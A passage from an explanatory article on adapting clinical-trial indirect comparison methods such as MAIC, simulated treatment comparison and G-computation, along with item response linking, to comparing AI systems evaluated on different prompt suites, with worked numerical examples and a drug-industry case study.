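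Neither method accounts for sampling error in suite 2's own mix of prompts. If B's developer had drawn the prompts at random from a larger pool, the 30% share of coding would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. An error of that size would shift A's weighted gap by only about 0.1.

### What pairing makes unnecessary

In a drug trial, the group that receives the new drug may by chance include more of the severe cases than the control group. Remiro-Azócar therefore proposed a two-stage MAIC, in which a second set of weights balances the groups within the company's own trial. In simulated trials that had 140 patients and closely resembled the competitor's trial, the second stage reduced the standard error from 0.516 to 0.386, even though the simulation had assigned treatments at random.

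Such an imbalance can't arise in suite 1, because A and C answered the same prompts and each prompt has the same weight for both systems. A model predicting from a prompt's features which system had answered it would give 50% for every prompt, so the second set of weights would all be equal. The second stage would be useful if the developer had saved money on human raters by giving A and C different random halves of the suite.

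### Choosing what to match

For an anchored comparison, Phillippo and colleagues recommend matching on every effect modifier but not on purely prognostic features. Most of the published applications they reviewed instead matched on as many characteristics as possible, 17 in one case.

Matching on a purely prognostic feature reduces precision without removing any bias. Suppose 70% of the prompts in suite 1 and 30% in suite 2 have an attached document. Attachments lower every system's pass rate equally, and they are as common among coding prompts as among writing prompts. Matching on attachments as well as task would reduce the effective sample size from 2,270 to about 1,290 and widen the margin of error from 2.8 points to 3.4. The estimate would still average −2.0. Difficulty usually does need to be matched, though, because it tends to change the gap between systems, measured in percentage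 points.

Matching an effect modifier can be necessary even when it already has the same share in both suites, because weighting on another feature can unbalance it. If half of each suite is in French, and French prompts make up 60% of coding but only 27% of writing in suite 1, then weighting by task alone reduces the French share of suite 1 from 50% to 37%. Including language in the matching keeps it at 50%.

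For a numerical feature, the analyst also has to decide whether to match the variance. Matching the mean is enough unless the relationship between the feature and A's gap is curved. To match the variance of length as well as its mean, the analyst adds squared length as another feature and centres it on the published mean squared plus the published standard deviation squared. If the mean is 800 words and the standard deviation is 300, squared length is centred on 640,000 + 90,000 = 730,000.

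This can greatly reduce precision. Phillippo and colleagues simulated a company trial of 500 people aged 45 to 75 and a competitor's trial of people aged 45 to 55, then matched both the mean and the standard deviation of age. The effective sample size fell to 186, and half the patients had weights below 0.07. The true difference between the drugs was −0.40 in log-odds. Bucher's method gave +0.33, which favours the wrong drug. MAIC gave −0.03, which is closer, but its interval ran from −1.04 to 0.98, too wide to choose between the drugs. According to Remiro-Azócar, early simulation studies found no benefit from matching variances, probably because of the lost precision. A reasonable default is to match averages, and to add the variance only when the results on suite 1 show a clear curve. If the summary reports the share of prompts in each length band, matching those shares is easier to interpret.

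Joint shares, such as the share of French coding prompts, are worth matching whenever the summary includes them. Each combination can enter the weighting as its own feature. Without joint shares, MAIC matches only the separate shares, and the combinations may still differ between the suites. In the earlier example of two suites that combined coding and French differently, every separate share already matches, so MAIC would give every prompt a weight of 1 and leave the 10-point error in A's gap unchanged.

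The weights correct only for differences between prompts. Phillippo and colleagues note that population adjustment can't remove differences in how the trials gave the treatments. Similarly, weighting can't correct for C reasoning longer in suite 2, or for a more lenient judge.

### When suite 1 lacks the right prompts

Weighting can't supply results on types of prompts that A never answered. Suppose 10% of suite 2 is translation and suite 1 has none. If the analyst includes translation as a feature, every prompt in suite 1 has a value of 0, below suite 2's published average of 0.1. The sum of the weights then keeps falling as the translation coefficient grows, so it has no minimum.

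That failure is at least visible. If the analyst instead drops translation from the matching and keeps coding at 30%, the software runs without an error and returns a gap of 8.8 points, because writing prompts take translation's 10% share. If C were 10 points better than A at translation, the real gap would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.4 points, so the software's figure would be 1.4 points too high.

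Suite 1 can also contain every feature but lack a combination the analyst needs. If all of suite 1's French prompts ask for code, no weights can make the suite half French and only 30% coding.

In a less extreme case, suite 1 has very few of the right prompts. If only 40 of its 4,000 prompts were writing prompts, those 40 would have to make up 70% of the total weight, so each would count as 70 prompts. The effective sample size would be about 80, and the margin of error would grow from 2.8 points to 12. A single odd prompt could then move A's gap by almost two points. For this reason, Phillippo and colleagues recommend checking the distribution of the weights as well as the effective sample size.

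Matching many features also shrinks the effective sample size, even when none of them is rare. If each feature has a 70% share in suite 1 and a 30% share in suite 2, and the features are unrelated to one another, each additional feature multiplies the effective sample size by 0.57.

| Features matched | Effective sample size | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,270 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1,290 | 5.4 |
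| 3 | 730 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 240 | 69 |
| 10 | 14 | 4,780 |

With five features, only about 10 of the 4,000 prompts have the rare value of all five, and those 10 carry 17% of the total weight. With ten features, suite 1 would probably contain no prompt with all ten rare values. The features of real prompts are often related, which makes the loss smaller.

Losses as large as the 43% in the coding and writing example are common in medicine. Phillippo and colleagues reviewed ten published applications, and only three reported an effective sample size. In those three, it was on average 80% smaller than the original number of patients, with reductions ranging from 57% to 98%.

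Some analysts cap the largest weights to limit their influence. Remiro-Azócar tested this by reducing every weight above the 95th percentile to that level. In simulated trials of 140 patients with poor overlap, capping reduced the standard error from 0.767 to 0.563 but increased the bias from 0.041 to 0.157, because the reweighted patients no longer matched the published averages. If the analyst in the example capped the weights at 1.5, coding would make up 40% of the weighted suite instead of 30%. A's gap would be 10.4 points, and B's lead would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.4.

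Adding prompts is a better remedy, though a drug company with a finished trial can rarely do the equivalent. If A and C are still available, the analyst can add several hundred writing or translation prompts to suite 1 and run both systems on them. The new prompts need to resemble those in suite 2, which may be difficult if B's developer keeps them private. If neither system is still available, the analyst can ask B's developer for results that exclude the missing kind of prompt, and compare A and B on the rest.

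### How well weighting works in simulations

Simulations can test MAIC against a known answer. In *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020) simulated pairs of trials with 100, 500 or 1,000 patients each and a yes-or-no outcome. Two numerical characteristics changed the drugs' effects. They also varied the overlap, meaning how much of the competitor's population lay within the range of the company's trial, and repeated every scenario 2,000 times. They matched both means and variances.

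MAIC did badly in most of these tests. It was unbiased only when the overlap was complete, and with no overlap it couldn't produce an estimate. The results at about 50% overlap depended on the size of the trials:

| Patients per trial | Result of MAIC at about 50% overlap |
|---|---|
| 100 | More biased than Bucher's method; no estimate in 23% of runs, and no bootstrap standard error in any |
| 500 | Less biased than Bucher's method; a bootstrap standard error in only 47% of runs |
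| 1,000 | Less biased than Bucher's method; the 95% interval contained the true value 90.7% of the time |

Two regression methods removed nearly all the bias in the same scenarios, as long as the relationships they assumed were correct. Phillippo and colleagues concluded that MAIC was unlikely to do consistently better than regression in any realistic setting. They also noted that weighting works best when the two populations overlap completely, but Bucher's method is then unlikely to have much bias for weighting to remove.

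A later study, *Assessing the Impact of Covariate Distribution and Positivity Violation* (Serret-Larmande, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. The researchers simulated eight scenarios 2,000 times each, with 250 patients in every treatment group. The patients' characteristics followed a bell curve, a skewed distribution or one with two peaks. In half the scenarios, the company's trial had few or no patients from part of the competitor's population. The researchers compared MAIC matched on means alone, MAIC matched on means and variances, and a standard weighting method that used individual data from both trials.

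MAIC that matched only means remained unbiased in the anchored comparisons, even when overlap was poor. The method that used all the individual data was biased when overlap was poor, because it weighted patients to match the whole distribution, which gave a few of them extreme weights. MAIC was less reliable when it matched variances as well as means. In one scenario with a two-peaked distribution and poor overlap, this version failed or gave absurd results in 73 of the 2,000 anchored runs.

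The design explains much of this success. In every scenario, the drug's effect on a numerical outcome changed linearly with one characteristic, so matching that characteristic's average was bound to give roughly the right effect, whatever the overlap. Phillippo and colleagues had also matched variances, and had measured a yes-or-no outcome in log-odds, where matching an average doesn't guarantee the right effect. For prompts, the 2025 result supports matching averages when the gap is in percentage points and changes linearly with the feature. The analyst can check that the change is linear only over the range that suite 1 covers. If the longest prompt in suite 1 has 2,000 words and some in suite 2 have 10,000, the weighted average length may match perfectly, but nobody knows how A does on prompts over 2,000 words.

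When Phillippo and colleagues left out one of the two effect modifiers, every method was biased, including regression. Serret-Larmande and colleagues also found that leaving out an important characteristic did more harm than choosing the wrong weighting method. An analyst who has time for only one improvement should therefore add another effect modifier to the summary of suite 2.

Prompt suites have some advantages over these simulated trials because they are often larger and many of their features are categories. Phillippo and colleagues expect MAIC to do about as well with yes-or-no features as it did with complete overlap, unless a feature's share in the company's trial is close to 0 or 1. The coding and writing example easily meets this condition, with 1,200 writing prompts in suite 1. A suite with only 40 writing prompts would not meet it, and regression would also have only those 40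 prompts from which to estimate performance on writing.

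## Modelling the results instead of reweighting the prompts

An alternative to reweighting is to model how A's and C's results depend on a prompt's features, then use the model to predict how both would do on suite 2's mix of prompts. Drug assessors call this a simulated treatment comparison (STC).

For gaps in percentage points, the regression that tested for effect modifiers is already such a model. In the coding and writing example, A's estimated gap is 4 points on writing and 16 points higher on coding. On suite 2's mix, A's gap is therefore 4 + 16 × 0.3 = 8.8 points, which is 2.0 points below B's 10.8. With a single yes-or-no feature, STC and MAIC always give the same estimate and the same standard error.

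To keep predicted pass rates below 100%, the analyst can use logistic regression, which models the log-odds instead. In the general form that Green gives, the model for A and C is

log-odds of passing = α + β·x + (γ + δ·x) × I,

where x holds the prompt's features and I is 1 for A and 0 for C. C's log-odds are α when every feature is zero, and β is how the features change them. A's advantage over C is γ when every feature is zero, and δ is how the features change that advantage. A purely prognostic feature has a δ of zero.

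### Averaging predictions instead of features

The original version of STC puts suite 2's average features into this formula, which biases the answer. In the earlier example, C passes 50% of hard prompts and 90% of easy ones, and A's odds of passing are 7/3 times C's on both. If suite 2 has equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, its average prompt is half easy. C's log-odds are 0 on hard prompts and 2.20 on easy ones, so the formula gives 1.10 for the average prompt, which is a pass rate of 75%. But C would pass only 70% of the suite. Similarly, the formula gives 87.5% for A, which would pass only 82.7%.

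The formula has predicted the result on a half-easy prompt, which doesn't exist. Because the logistic curve flattens towards 100%, this prediction differs from the average of the predictions for easy and hard prompts. The error is small when pass rates stay near the middle of the curve. In the coding and writing example, where pass rates run from 50% to 70%, the same shortcut puts A's gap at 8.81 points instead of 8.80.

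G-computation fixes the problem by averaging predictions instead of features:

1. Fit the model to the results on suite 1.
2. Simulate a large set of prompts with suite 2's mix of features.
3. Predict the chance that A passes each simulated prompt, and the chance that C does.
4. Average each system's predictions to get its pass rate.
5. Calculate A's gap from the two pass rates, on the chosen scale, and subtract B's.

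With 500 hard and 500 easy simulated prompts, the average prediction is 70% for C and 82.7% for A, as it should be. If the features only sort prompts into categories and the summary gives the share of prompts in each, the analyst can average the predictions by hand.

Numerical features require more guesswork. If the summary says that prompts in suite 2 average 800 words with a standard deviation of 300, the analyst has to choose a shape for the distribution of lengths and decide how length correlates with the other features, usually by copying the correlations from suite 1. Phillippo and colleagues tested a related method that makes the same assumptions, and found no bias when both the shapes and the correlations were wrong. But their correlations only ranged from 0 to 0.5, a much smaller difference than if all the French prompts asked for code in one suite and for writing in the other.

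Green has deprecated plain STC in an R package for these comparisons and recommends G-computation instead. The package also has a Bayesian version, which repeats the prediction for many plausible sets of coefficients and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

### Why odds ratios do not average

The example with hard and easy prompts has another odd property.

| Prompts | C passes | A passes | Odds ratio |
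|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (half) | 50% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Easy (half) | 90% | 95.5% | 2.33 |
| All | 70% | 82.7% | 2.05 |

A multiplies the odds of passing by 2.33 on every prompt, but the odds ratio for the whole suite is only 2.05. Both figures are correct. In *Marginal and conditional summary measures*, Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues (2025) call 2.33 a conditional odds ratio, because it holds for prompts of a given kind, and 2.05 the marginal odds ratio, because it compares the two systems' overall pass rates. The marginal ratio averages the pass rates before converting them to odds, while a conditional ratio converts them first, within each kind of prompt.

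Gaps in percentage points do average, so A's gaps of 20 points on hard prompts and 5.5 on easy ones become 12.7 for the whole suite. Ratios of pass rates average to the overall ratio only if each kind of prompt is weighted by how many C passes. With that weighting, A's ratios of 1.40 on hard prompts and 1.06 on easy ones average to 1.18.

An odds ratio also depends on which features the model includes. Suppose A's odds of passing are the same multiple of C's on every coding prompt, although some prompts are harder than others. If luck affects the two answers independently, the chance that only A passes a given prompt, divided by the chance that only C passes it, equals that multiple. In the coding and writing example, A and C disagree on 30% of coding prompts and A's gap is 20 points, so only A passes 25% and only C passes 5%. The multiple is therefore 5, while the overall coding pass rates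 of 70% and 50% give an odds ratio of 2.33. Software for paired data often reports the per-prompt ratio, and comparing that with a ratio calculated from B's published pass rates would strongly favour A.

The earlier advice to ignore purely prognostic features needs an exception for marginal odds ratios. A's odds ratio in the table is the same at each difficulty, but its ratio for the whole suite depends on the mix of difficulties. If B were as good as A and suite 2 had only hard prompts, B's odds ratio would be 2.33. Dividing A's 2.05 by 2.33 would make A's odds look 12% lower than B's, though the systems are equally good. As Remiro-Azócar and colleagues explain, a marginal odds ratio depends on the whole distribution of the prognostic features. An analyst who compares odds ratios calculated from suite totals therefore has to match difficulty, even where it is purely prognostic in log-odds.

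### Which estimates can be subtracted

The summary of suite 2 gives overall pass rates for B and C, so B's odds ratio is marginal. The estimate for A has to be marginal too.

| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Bucher's method, using suite totals | Marginal |
| MAIC | Marginal |
| STC with average features inserted | Conditional, for a prompt with average features |
| STC with G-computation | Marginal |
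| Multilevel network meta-regression | Marginal, or the average of the conditional effects |

Mixing conditional and marginal odds ratios can reverse the result. Suppose B is slightly better than A on both hard and easy prompts, and its odds of passing are 2.5 times C's on every prompt. If suite 2 has equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, B passes 83.6% of them and its marginal odds ratio against C is 2.18. An analyst who inserted average features into the model would get 2.33 for A and wrongly conclude that A was better. G-computation gives 2.05 for A, which puts B ahead.

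When A beats C and A's odds ratio is about the same on every prompt, this mistake favours A, because the conditional ratio is further from 1 than the marginal one. This benefits the developer with the prompt-level data. Phillippo and colleagues found no noticeable bias from the mismatch in their own simulations, but note that other simulations did. The mismatch may matter more for prompts than for patients, since a suite can easily contain both prompts that C nearly always passes and prompts it nearly always fails.

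If B's developer publishes only an odds ratio from a regression, G-computation doesn't help, because that ratio is conditional on the features in the regression. An analyst could get a comparable ratio for A only by using the same features in A's model, so it is better to ask the developer for the pass rates.

### More than two suites

Multilevel network meta-regression fits one model to all the suites at once. For a suite with prompt-level data, it models each result with the formula above, using a separate α for each suite and a separate γ and δ for each system. For a suite with only a published summary, it averages the model's predictions over the suite's prompt mix and fits that average to the published pass rate. Because the averaging happens inside the model, the method doesn't mix marginal and conditional effects.

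Phillippo and colleagues illustrate the network method with four trials of six treatments for psoriasis, a skin disease. They had individual data from three of the trials and wanted to compare two drugs, ixekizumab and secukinumab, using a third drug as the baseline. MAIC and STC had to leave out one trial because it hadn't tested the baseline drug, but the network method could include it through its placebo group. The network method estimated an advantage for ixekizumab of 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.58), compared with 0.28 (0.00 to 0.56) for MAIC and 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.52) for STC. The trials had similar patients, so the main benefit was the narrower interval.

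With only two suites, and prompt-level data for only one, the model can't estimate how features change B's gap. It has to assume that the same features change A's gap and B's gap by the same amount (the shared effect modifier assumption). This was plausible for the psoriasis drugs, because both block the same molecule. It might also be plausible for two versions of one developer's model, but there is less reason to expect it of rival models with different training data.

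The comparison on suite 2's mix doesn't depend on this assumption, but a comparison on any other mix can be badly wrong. In the coding and writing example, the assumption implies that A is 2.0 points behind B on every mix, but on suite 1's mix A is actually 6.0 points ahead. When Phillippo and colleagues simulated drugs with different effect modifiers, their estimates were likewise unbiased for the patients in the competitor's trial but biased for those in the company's own.

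More suites can make the assumption unnecessary. Suppose B's developer also reports a gap of 9.2 points on another 4,000 prompts, 70% of them coding. Together with the 10.8 points on suite 2, this gives two equations:

0.3 × (gap on coding) + 0.7 × (gap on writing) = 10.8

0.7 × (gap on coding) + 0.3 × (gap on writing) = 9.2.

The solution correctly gives gaps of 8 points on coding and 12 on writing. But the difference between them, −4 points, has a standard error of about 3, so the data provide only weak evidence that the task matters for B. The solution also assumes that no other difference between the two suites changes B's gap. If B's developer published the results by task for suite 2 alone, the standard error would be about 1.9 and no other suite would be needed.

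### Predicting a leaderboard for any mix of prompts

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* applies much the same idea to votes comparing models' answers. The researchers took language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced the layer that produces text with one that produces a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 models. They trained the modified models on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Given a prompt, a trained model predicts how often any of the 130 models would beat any other, without generating an answer.

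The method ranks the models on a particular mix of prompts by averaging the predicted win rates over that mix and fitting new strengths to the averages. This is G-computation applied to win rates, and the new strengths are marginal.

The researchers tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of the training data. An ordinary leaderboard, which gives each model one strength for all prompts, predicted these votes better than a coin flip. The best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on a coin flip. In a second test, the researchers averaged predictions over Chinese prompts and over mathematics prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with ones calculated from actual votes in those categories. With 100 to 250 prompts, the predicted win rates were about as close to the actual ones as the limited number of votes allowed,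 whereas an ordinary leaderboard needs thousands of votes to stabilize.

They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025 it scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the best model it could choose from. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, the largest router also beat every model available to it. These results show that the method can often pick a good model for a prompt. They are weaker evidence on whether it correctly estimates the size of the gap between models, which an indirect comparison requires. The Chinese and mathematics prompts are better evidence on that, but they came from the same website as the training data.

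The method lets each model's strength vary differently with the prompt, so A and B don't need to share effect modifiers. But it needs votes on B's answers to many different prompts, which a published summary of suite 2 doesn't contain. It would suit a buyer choosing between two models that already have many votes on Chatbot Arena. The buyer could supply a few hundred typical prompts from its own staff and get a comparison for that mix, as long as the voters' preferences resemble the buyer's.

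### Linking suites with item response models

If some systems were tested on both suites, an item response model, such as the Rasch model, can use their results to put both suites on one scale.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this within single benchmarks in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. To measure a model's ability with a few well-chosen questions, they first had to estimate the properties of every question from the answers of more than 3,000 models. Analysing a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they divided each one into 6 to 50 subsets and analysed them separately, which left every subset with its own scale.

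Because all the models had answered all the questions, the two scales were linked by a method called common-person linking. It stretches and shifts one scale until the models have the same average ability and the same spread on both. If the models' abilities average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the first subset, and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the second, the analyst multiplies abilities on the second by 1.25 and adds 0.325. The analyst then converts the second subset's question difficulties in the same way.

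The method assumes that AI models keep about the same relative standing from one subset to the next. That is reasonable for parts of a single benchmark, and the statistical model fit acceptably or well on all five benchmarks tested. The assumption is less plausible when one suite is mostly coding and the other mostly writing, because an AI model's standing may change with the task. Educational testers would call this differential item functioning.

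Li and colleagues also checked whether the question properties hold for models that weren't used to estimate them. They predicted each model's full score on ARC, the set of science questions, from a short test. The average error was 3.2 to 3.4 points for a random selection of models, and 4.4 to 4.5 points both for a held-out family of models and for models released later. That is accurate enough to place a model among thousands, but the error is as large as A's apparent lead of 4.4 points over B. Part of the error comes from using as few as 30 questions.

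Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link entire benchmarks using only published average scores, which are all the analyst has for suite 2. Their model, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

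This model has no interactions, in the sense that a more capable AI system gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. It therefore can't represent the example in which A is better at coding and B at writing. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a system, and their model's prediction errors show where it falls short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An analyst comparing a Claude model's coding results with a Gemini model's image results would count both specialities as general capability.

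Linking adds little to Bucher's method when C is the only system tested on both suites. The analyst can't tell from one system whether the suites have different spreads, and so has to assume that α is the same for both. C's two scores then determine the difference in difficulty, and the estimate of A minus B is Bucher's subtraction in log-odds, with the same bias from the prompt mix.

If 20 other systems had also taken both suites, the analyst could estimate much better how the suites differ in difficulty and spread, and any peculiarity of C would matter less. But suite 1 would still consist mostly of the prompts that A is best at, and the model would still attribute A's high score there to general ability. Removing that bias requires a model with separate abilities for coding and writing, and results that show how A and B do on each.

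### Choosing between modelling and weighting

For gaps in percentage points, regression and MAIC need the same data, but regression uses it more efficiently when adjusting for several features. Suppose again that each feature appears in 70% of the prompts in suite 1 and 30% of those in suite 2, and that the features are unrelated. The table shows how many equally weighted prompts would give an estimate of A's gap as precise as the adjusted estimate from 4,000 prompts.

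| Features | MAIC | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,270 | 2,270 |
| 2 | 1,290 | 1,580 |
| 3 | 730 | 1,220 |
| 5 | 240 | 830 |
| 10 | 14 | 460 |

Each feature multiplies the variance by 1.76 with MAIC but adds only 0.76 times the original variance with regression, so the variance grows much more slowly with regression. The regression figures assume that the differences between A and C have about the same spread on all kinds of prompt.

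Regression gains this precision by assuming that each feature adds its own amount to A's gap, whatever the prompt's other features. If having two particular features together adds a further 20 points to A's gap, a regression without a term for that combination would put the gap on suite 2's mix 3.2 points too low. MAIC would estimate it correctly, as long as the features are unrelated in both suites. The analyst can add the missing term, but ten features form 45 pairs, and adding a term for every pair would lose much of the gain in precision. When only a few features need adjusting, it is reasonable to run both methods. If they disagree by more than chance would explain, the regression is probably missing a curved effect or a combination of features.

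When MAIC fails because there are too many features or too little overlap, regression still gives an answer, but it may have to extrapolate. In the earlier example, the longest prompt in suite 1 has 2,000 words and some in suite 2 have 10,000. If A's lead over C is 12 points at 1,000 words and shrinks by 2 points for every extra 1,000, a straight line predicts that C beats A by 6 points on the 10,000-word prompts. Suite 1 has no prompts that long to check this prediction against.

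Phillippo and colleagues simulated this problem. When the two groups of patients didn't overlap, STC and multilevel network meta-regression were unbiased if the straight line continued beyond the company's data, and biased if it levelled off there. With about 50% overlap, the levelling off caused no noticeable bias, because most of the competitor's patients were within or close to the range where the line held.

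## Choosing the target mix, and why two honest analyses can disagree

In the coding and writing example, weighting and modelling both put A 2.0 points behind B, but only on a mix of 30% coding prompts. That is suite 2's mix, and the analyst had to use it because the published summary gives B's gap only for that mix. It may not be the mix anyone is interested in, since B's developer picked it for its own reasons and a buyer's staff may send quite different prompts.

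A's gap is 20 points on coding and 4 on writing, while B's is 8 and 12. On a mix with a share s of coding, A's lead over B is therefore

(4 + 16s) − (12 − 4s) = 20s − 8 points.

A leads by 6.0 points on suite 1's mix, trails by 2.0 on suite 2's, and ties with B at 40% coding.

B's developer could run the same analysis with its own data. It has prompt-level data for suite 2 but only a summary of suite 1, so it would weight suite 2 to match suite 1's 70% coding, which lowers B's gap from 10.8 points to 9.2. Subtracting that from A's published gap of 15.2 puts A ahead by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 8.8. A's developer, weighting suite 1, gets an interval of −4.8 to +0.8. The two intervals don't overlap, but neither developer has made a mistake. Each weighted its own data to match its rival's mix, so they estimated the difference between A and B for different mixes.

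### The MAIC paradox

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A critical assessment of matching-adjusted indirect comparisons in relation to target populations*, describe the same disagreement between two drug companies and call it the MAIC paradox. They invented two trials of 1,200 patients each, one comparing drug A with a placebo, C, and the other comparing drug B with C. The patients' race is the only effect modifier, and these are the shares who survive:

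| Trial | Patients | Share of trial | New drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | Black | 1/3 | 90% | 40% |
| A against C | Non-Black | 2/3 | 20% | 10% |
| B against C | Black | 2/3 | 60% | 40% |
| B against C | Non-Black | 1/3 | 50% | 10% |

Over its whole trial, each drug improves the log-odds of survival by 1.12, so Bucher's method gives a difference of zero.

Company A then weights its patients so that two-thirds are Black, as in B's trial. This raises drug A's advantage over placebo to 1.54 and puts it ahead of drug B by 0.425 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.802). Company B weights its patients so that a third are Black, which raises drug B's advantage over placebo to 1.52 and puts it ahead of drug A by 0.402 (0.014 to 0.790). Each company can report a statistically significant advantage for its own drug. They used the same method on the same two trials and adjusted for the same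 characteristic, and each result is correct for its mix of patients.

In the paradox, each company finds its own drug ahead because it tested that drug mostly on the patients the drug helps less, so weighting towards the rival's patients makes the drug look better. In the coding and writing example, each suite leans towards the task on which its developer's system has the larger gap, so weighting makes that system look worse and each developer finds its rival ahead. Developers who write their own prompts seem more likely to be in the second situation.

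More competitors make the problem worse. Phillippo and colleagues consider four new drugs, each tested by its maker only against the same placebo. If each maker weighted its patients to match each rival's trial, the four would produce twelve comparisons, which would not form a single ranking.

### The dispute over secukinumab and adalimumab

In 2016, two companies reached conflicting results about drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that mainly affects the spine. *The possibilities and results of indirect comparison of biological agents* (Erdes, 2016) reports that Novartis, which makes secukinumab, and AbbVie, which makes adalimumab, each sponsored a MAIC of the two drugs, and that both analyses appeared at the same congress in London. Novartis's analysis found secukinumab more effective, while AbbVie's found the drugs about equally effective and adalimumab better value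 for money.

The medical news site MDedge reported that the two analyses drew on nearly the same trials. A table in *The need for comparative data in spondyloarthritis* (Choy, Baraliakos and colleagues, 2019) shows that Novartis had the patient records for secukinumab and AbbVie had those for adalimumab. Novartis weighted its records to match AbbVie's published trial, and AbbVie weighted its records to match Novartis's published trials. Phillippo and colleagues find it ironic that each company thereby assumed its competitor's trial was more representative. Weighting could not make AbbVie's patients fully match Novartis's, because Novartis had included patients who had already tried other treatments and AbbVie had not.

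The companies probably disagreed for reasons beyond their different target populations. Jiang and colleagues note that they also matched different sets of patient characteristics. According to Erdes, AbbVie looked at results after 16 weeks and Novartis at results after 52. *An Overview of Adalimumab Therapy for Ankylosing Spondylitis* describes an analysis led by Maksymowych, who had presented Novartis's results in London. The overview reports no difference between the drugs in comparisons anchored on placebo, which were possible only up to week 12. Secukinumab did better only in the unanchored comparisons from week 16 onwards. At week 16, its odds of a response on the less demanding of two measures were 1.60 times as high as adalimumab's (1.01 to 2.54). So the companies may have disagreed partly because one of them relied on comparisons without a shared baseline.

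A later head-to-head trial didn't settle the matter either. It tested the drugs in psoriatic arthritis, a related disease. *The Role of the IL-23/IL-17 Pathway in the Pathogenesis of Spondyloarthritis* reports response rates of 67% for secukinumab and 62% for adalimumab, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07).

If the developers of A and B publish conflicting comparisons, a buyer should check more than the prompt mix. The developers may have matched different features, scored the answers differently, or compared raw scores without using the shared baseline, C. A buyer can tell which of these differences caused the conflict only if both developers state what they did on each.

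### When one answer would hold for every mix

The two developers would agree if A's lead over B were the same on every kind of prompt. The shared effect modifier assumption implies that it is when gaps are measured in percentage points, because coding prompts add the same amount to each system's gap over the baseline, and that amount cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

An analyst can't tell from the summary of suite 2 whether this is true. B's gap of 10.8 points could come from 22 points on coding and 6 on writing, or from 8 on coding and 12 on writing. In the first case, B is 2 points better than A at both tasks, so its lead of 2.0 points holds for every mix. In the second case, which is the true one in the example, A is 12 points better at coding and 8 points worse at writing. Adding prompts to suite 1 would tell the analyst more about A but nothing about B. Jiang and colleagues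 conclude that the assumption can't be tested statistically with two trials and patient data for only one, so an analyst has to defend it using knowledge of the disease and the drugs.

Phillippo and colleagues think the assumption is likely to hold for drugs of the same class, which work in the same way, and unlikely to hold for drugs of different classes. One practical reason they give is that, without the assumption, an agency might have to recommend one drug at age 50, a second at 60 and a third at 70, which would be very unusual for drugs of one class. This reason is weak for AI systems, because a buyer can easily send coding prompts to one system and writing prompts to another.

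Two versions of one model are probably the closest equivalent to two drugs of the same class. If B is A after a minor update, or A with its weights compressed to save memory, both may well improve on C for the same kinds of prompt and by similar amounts. But the assumption fails if the developer gave the newer version extra training in coding, and release notes that advertise better coding are a good reason to doubt it. For models from rival developers, Chatbot Arena evidence counts against the assumption, since the ranks of Qwen-Max and Grok-4 differed sharply between coding and creative prompts.

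Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. The 2016 NICE document says that if the assumption holds, the comparison applies to any population, and European Union guidance says the same. Chandler and Ishak show that this isn't generally true of marginal odds ratios, or of any measure on a scale other than the one where the assumption holds. Suppose A multiplies C's odds of passing by 7/3 on every prompt and B multiplies them by 9. No feature of the prompts changes either gap in log-odds, so the assumption holds on that scale. But on hard prompts, which C passes half the time, A passes 70% and B 90%, a difference of 20 points. On easy prompts, which C passes 90% of the time, A passes 95.5% and B 98.8%, a difference of 3.3 points. The marginal odds ratio of B to A changes less, from 3.9 on the hard prompts to 3.5 on an equal mix of hard and easy ones.

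Chandler and Ishak also describe how easily people rely on the assumption without saying so. For example, a company estimates the difference between two drugs in its competitor's patients, then uses that estimate in a cost model for its own patients or the general public. A buyer makes the same assumption when it reads that B is 2 points better and applies that figure to the prompts its own staff send.

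An analyst who doubts the assumption can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If d is how many points larger B's gap is on coding than on writing, A's lead over B is

−2.0 + (s − 0.3) × (16 − d) points.

On suite 1's mix, where s is 0.7, the results are as follows.

| B's gap on coding minus its gap on writing | A's lead on suite 1's mix |
|---|---|
| 16 points, the same as for A | −2.0 |
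| 11 points | 0 |
| 0 points | 4.4 |
| −4 points, the true value | 6.0 |

B is ahead on this mix only if coding adds more than 11 points to its gap. The third row matches Bucher's unadjusted estimate, so that estimate is correct for suite 1's mix if B's gap is the same on every task. The calculation needs no further data from B's developer, but the answer still depends on how much one believes coding changes B's gap.

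### Naming the mix and moving both gaps to it

Phillippo and colleagues recommend that every submission to NICE state its target population and give an estimate for it. They expect the target will usually be British patients described in a registry or cohort study, who may not resemble the patients in either trial. The equivalent for a buyer is a record of the prompts its staff send. The buyer can label a random sample of these prompts by the rule used for the suites, then use the share of prompts in each category as the target mix.

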